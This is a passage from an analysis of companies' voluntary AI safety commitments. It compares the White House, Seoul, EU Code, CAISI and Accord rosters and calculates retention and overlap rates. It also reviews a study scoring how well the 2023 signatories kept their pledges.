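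His absence could still have mattered in practice. Huang had helped write the Accord and persuade others to sign it, and a successor might have been less interested in a voluntary text with no deadlines. Kress made no known statement about the Accord, and neither of Nvidia's announcements mentions it.

Nvidia's board recently set up two committees of independent directors, one to investigate the reports about Huang and another to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. Neither is responsible for overseeing the safeguards on the company's own models, which the Accord assigns to a board committee.

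## How many names carried over, and how each cohort kept its promises

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies on all five sets of safety commitments: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, the CAISI testing agreements and the Accord. Together, the latest rosters include 39 different companies, 27 of which appear on only one.

The table covers the 26 companies that joined the White House or Seoul commitments. The names come from the lists in Akin Gump, AGORA, MLex and Hindustan Times, the European Commission's September 2026 list, and the CAISI agreements that NIST and MeriTalk reported.

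| Company | July 2023 | Sept. 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Seoul additions 2025 | EU Code | CAISI | Accord | Frontier training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | Yes |
| Anthropic | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| Google | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| Inflection | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | Probably stopped in 2024 |
| Meta | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | Yes |
| Microsoft | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | Yes |
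| OpenAI | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| Adobe | | ✓ | | | | | | Never |
| Cohere | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | Smaller models |
| IBM | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | Smaller models |
| Nvidia | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ | Yes |
| Palantir | | ✓ | | | | | | Never |
| Salesforce | | ✓ | | | | | | Never |
| Scale AI | | ✓ | | | | | | Never |
| Stability AI | | ✓ | | | | | | Never |
| Apple | Joined July 2024 | | | | | | | Smaller models |
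| G42 | | | ✓ | | | | | Smaller models |
| Mistral | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | Yes |
| Naver | | | ✓ | | | | | Smaller models |
| Samsung Electronics | | | ✓ | | | | | Smaller models |
| Technology Innovation Institute | | | ✓ | | | | | Smaller models |
| xAI | | | ✓ | | Safety chapter | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| Zhipu | | | ✓ | | | | | Yes |
| 01.AI | | | | ✓ | | | | Probably stopped by 2025 |
| Magic | | | | ✓ | | | | Unknown |
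| MiniMax | | | | ✓ | | | | Yes |

The last column is a generous judgement. "Yes" includes companies that train large general-purpose models but trail the leaders. "Smaller models" means that a company trains its own models, but they are well short of the frontier. "Never" means that the company's main business was something else.

Nvidia joined in 2023 as a chip company and has since moved towards the frontier. In June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 47.7 on its intelligence index, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

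Of the companies that appear once, six are on the White House roster: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Eight are on the Seoul roster: 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other 13 have no row in the table because they are only on the EU list: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer.

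Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also the only companies on all three American rosters. Meta would be the fourth if it signed a testing agreement. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta*, reported in June that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, but no agreement between Meta and CAISI has come to light since. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

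### Retention and overlap

Fifteen companies joined the White House commitments in the two rounds of 2023, and 16 were on the Seoul roster of May 2024. Nine companies are on both lists, so there are 22 different companies in total.

$$\text{retention} = \frac{9}{15} = 60\% \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{9}{22} \approx 41\%$$

The two 2023 cohorts behaved very differently. Retention was 7/7 (100%) for the July companies and 2/8 (25%) for the September ones.

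In February 2025 the Seoul roster grew to 20 companies. Nvidia, which joined then, was already on the White House roster, so the number of shared names rose to 10.

$$\text{retention} = \frac{10}{15} \approx 67\% \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{10}{15 + 20 - 10} = \frac{10}{25} = 40\%$$

Retention went up while overlap slipped, because the other three additions had never joined the White House commitments.

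The EU list has 22 names, counting xAI. It includes seven of the 15 companies from 2023, a retention rate of 47%. The two lists name 30 different companies between them, so the overlap is 7/30 (23%). The overlap is low mainly because 13 companies appear only on the EU list.

Four of the seven July companies (57%) and five of the 15 (33%) signed the Accord. Its overlap with the 15 is 5/16 (31%), since xAI is the only signatory from outside them. All six Accord companies are on the Seoul roster of 20, so retention from Seoul and overlap with it are both 6/20 (30%).

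Including Apple, or removing the two companies that probably stopped frontier training, changes the results only a little.

| Comparison with the 2023 White House names | As published | With Apple | Without Inflection and 01.AI | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024: retention | 9/15 (60%) | 9/16 (56%) | 8/14 (57%) | 8/15 (53%) |
| Seoul, May 2024: overlap | 9/22 (41%) | 9/23 (39%) | 8/21 (38%) | 8/22 (36%) |
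| Seoul, February 2025: retention | 10/15 (67%) | 10/16 (63%) | 9/14 (64%) | 9/15 (60%) |
| Seoul, February 2025: overlap | 10/25 (40%) | 10/26 (38%) | 9/23 (39%) | 9/24 (38%) |
| The Accord: retention | 5/15 (33%) | 5/16 (31%) | 5/14 (36%) | 5/15 (33%) |
| The Accord: overlap | 5/16 (31%) | 5/17 (29%) | 5/15 (33%) | 5/16 (31%) |

Apple doesn't really belong in the May 2024 rows, since it joined the White House commitments two months after Seoul, but removing it changes no figure by more than seven percentage points. The July cohort is more sensitive to removing a company because it is small. Without Inflection, the Accord has four of six July companies instead of four of seven, and retention rises from 57% to 67%.

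Removing the companies that never trained frontier models changes retention much more. Seven of the 15 companies train them in 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. All seven were on the Seoul roster by February 2025 (100%, compared with 67% of all 15), and five signed the Accord (71%, compared with 33%). The choice of group relies on hindsight, though, since few people would have included Nvidia in 2023.

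### Different documents, different guests

The 15 names in 2023, 20 by early 2025 and six in September 2026 come from different documents, which their hosts offered to different companies. The drop to six doesn't by itself mean that companies abandoned their commitments, because those missing from the latest list may not have been asked to sign.

The share of companies on one roster that also signed the next equals the share that had the chance to sign multiplied by the share of those that did. For the Accord, both can be roughly estimated from Hindustan Times's guest list. At least eight of the 15 companies from 2023 had someone at the White House lunch: the five that signed the Accord, plus Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir.

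$$\frac{5}{15} = \frac{8}{15} \times \frac{5}{8}$$

On these numbers, five of the eight companies at the lunch signed, or 63%. Seven of the ten missing companies may never have had the opportunity to sign. The split is approximate because the published guest list is incomplete and because attending the lunch doesn't prove that a company was offered that opportunity.

Who signs a document also depends on its content. Tom's Hardware reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and Mistral, signed a 2026 letter on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies on every safety roster, did not sign. They mostly sell access to closed models, so they had little to gain from the letter.

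The government's review of new models, which the White House discussed with companies in August 2026, shows how participants can be selected privately. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. A source told her that only a handful were in the room. The administration didn't plan to publish the terms, and open-weight models appear to fall outside them, so a developer that releases all its weights might have nothing to submit. The table omits the framework because there is no published list of participants, although the framework may matter more than some of the rosters the table includes.

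The Accord is similarly narrow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) still counted six signatories on 26 October. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) noted a complaint that the Accord's controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry.

A company named on a roster agreed to the commitments, however the host chose whom to invite, but a missing name is little evidence that a company refused or withdrew. The rosters therefore show that every July company joined at Seoul, and that every company in the Accord had already made a safety commitment. They don't establish that ten companies dropped out between 2023 and the Accord.

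Changes within a single roster are also safe to compare because the document stays the same. All 16 original Seoul names are still listed, and neither of the first two CAISI partners is known to have left. The EU Code started with 26 full signatories, as Kroet reported, and 18 of them (69%) remained in September 2026. It is the only roster with measurable attrition, and none of the eight missing companies was a frontier developer.

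The EU Code also comes closest to being open to any company, so staying out of it, as Meta did, is more clearly a choice than being absent from the Seoul or White House commitments.

### How the White House signatories scored

Signing later commitments doesn't show that a company kept its earlier ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, is the fullest attempt to measure whether companies kept the White House commitments. The researchers scored all 16 companies, including Apple.

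The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its models itself, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. A company gets a point when its own published documents show that it does what the indicator describes. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and they stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

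The companies scored an average of 16 points out of 30, or 53%. In the July cohort, OpenAI scored 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, Amazon and Meta 20 each, and Inflection 11. In the September cohort, IBM scored 16, Nvidia and Salesforce 15 each, Palantir 14, Cohere 13, Scale AI 12, and Adobe and Stability AI 11 each. Apple scored lowest, with 4, but had only had five months to carry out its commitments.

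The July companies averaged 69.0% and the September companies 44.6%. Grouping the study's scores by commitment shows where the difference comes from.

| Commitment | July 2023 cohort | September 2023 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 38% |
| Security of model weights | 38% | 13% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Watermarks and records of origin | 100% | 97% |
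| Public reports | 76% | 61% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| All 30 indicators | 69% | 45% |

The researchers gave full marks for watermarking to the half of the 16 companies whose models produced neither images nor sound. Without the four watermarking indicators, the cohorts' averages drop to 64% and 37%, so these automatic points made the gap between the cohorts look slightly smaller.

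No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they already had agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft now have similar agreements, so they would presumably get that point too.

### Weaker effort or a poor fit

The researchers suspect that the July companies' business practices match the commitments better. They point out that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. A zero for weight security at Scale AI or Salesforce therefore isn't much of a failing. The researchers recommend that future commitments distinguish between roles in the industry.

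The September cohort did worst on reporting flaws. Poor fit doesn't explain these scores, because any company with an AI product can pay outsiders to report its faults. Adobe, which sells design software, extended its bounty programme to cover its Firefly image generator. Salesforce also had a bounty programme but scored zero because it didn't specify that its AI systems were included. Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI also scored zero, though they all trained their own models.

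Cohere, IBM and Nvidia all train language models, so the commitments should have suited them better than the rest of the September cohort. They averaged 49%, while the other five averaged 42%. If poor fit were the main cause of the cohort's low scores, these three should have been much closer to the July average of 69%. Lack of money can't explain IBM's or Nvidia's score either. Palantir, which isn't known for training models, is the only company with full marks for weight security in the study's figures.

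Inflection's score is a reason to doubt that the signing date mattered much. The company joined in July and trained large models, but it scored 37%, the same as the lowest score in the September cohort. Most of its staff had left nine months before the evidence cut-off. According to the study, MIT Technology Review asked the seven July companies on the first anniversary of the commitments about their progress, and only Inflection didn't reply.

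The other six July companies averaged 74%, and they are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership earned them points directly, since the researchers counted it as evidence of sharing information about risks. All six are large or well-funded developers that the public and politicians watch closely, which gives them a reason to document what they do.

Poor fit therefore probably accounts for the smaller part of the gap. The rest is a mixture of doing less and publishing less, which the study can't separate. Adobe, for instance, tested Firefly internally but didn't get the point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish reports, so a company could lose points for not disclosing work it had done.

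### Limits of the scores

The study applied one set of indicators to both cohorts, although the July and September texts cover different models. It generally scored each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024. Inflection's best model was probably out of scope, so some of the company's zeros may not be broken promises. There are no scores from before July 2023, so a high score doesn't show that a company changed anything because of its pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without pledging.

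The published paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but its detailed figures give them 47% and 40%. The scores above follow the detailed figures, which are the only ones that match the cohort averages. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, but small differences between companies shouldn't carry much weight.

The evidence is also out of date. The study praised Anthropic for a web page that matched the company's actions to each of its commitments, but Anthropic had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website by the time the study came out in August 2025.

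### Later grades for the same companies

Later assessments cover different promises but mostly show the same pattern. Six of the seven July companies published a Seoul safety framework on time, as did one of the two September companies that joined in May 2024. Only two of the seven newcomers at Seoul published one on time, as did one of the four companies added in February 2025, though those four had just three days to do it.

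Of the six top scorers in the White House study, all but Amazon had frameworks with every element METR looked for in its December 2025 comparison. G42's framework also had every element, although the company had never joined the White House commitments, so a company's cohort does not fully predict what it will publish.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which considers companies' conduct as well as their documents, also fits the pattern. Anthropic, a July 2023 signatory, ranks highest, and Mistral, which joined at Seoul, ranks lowest.
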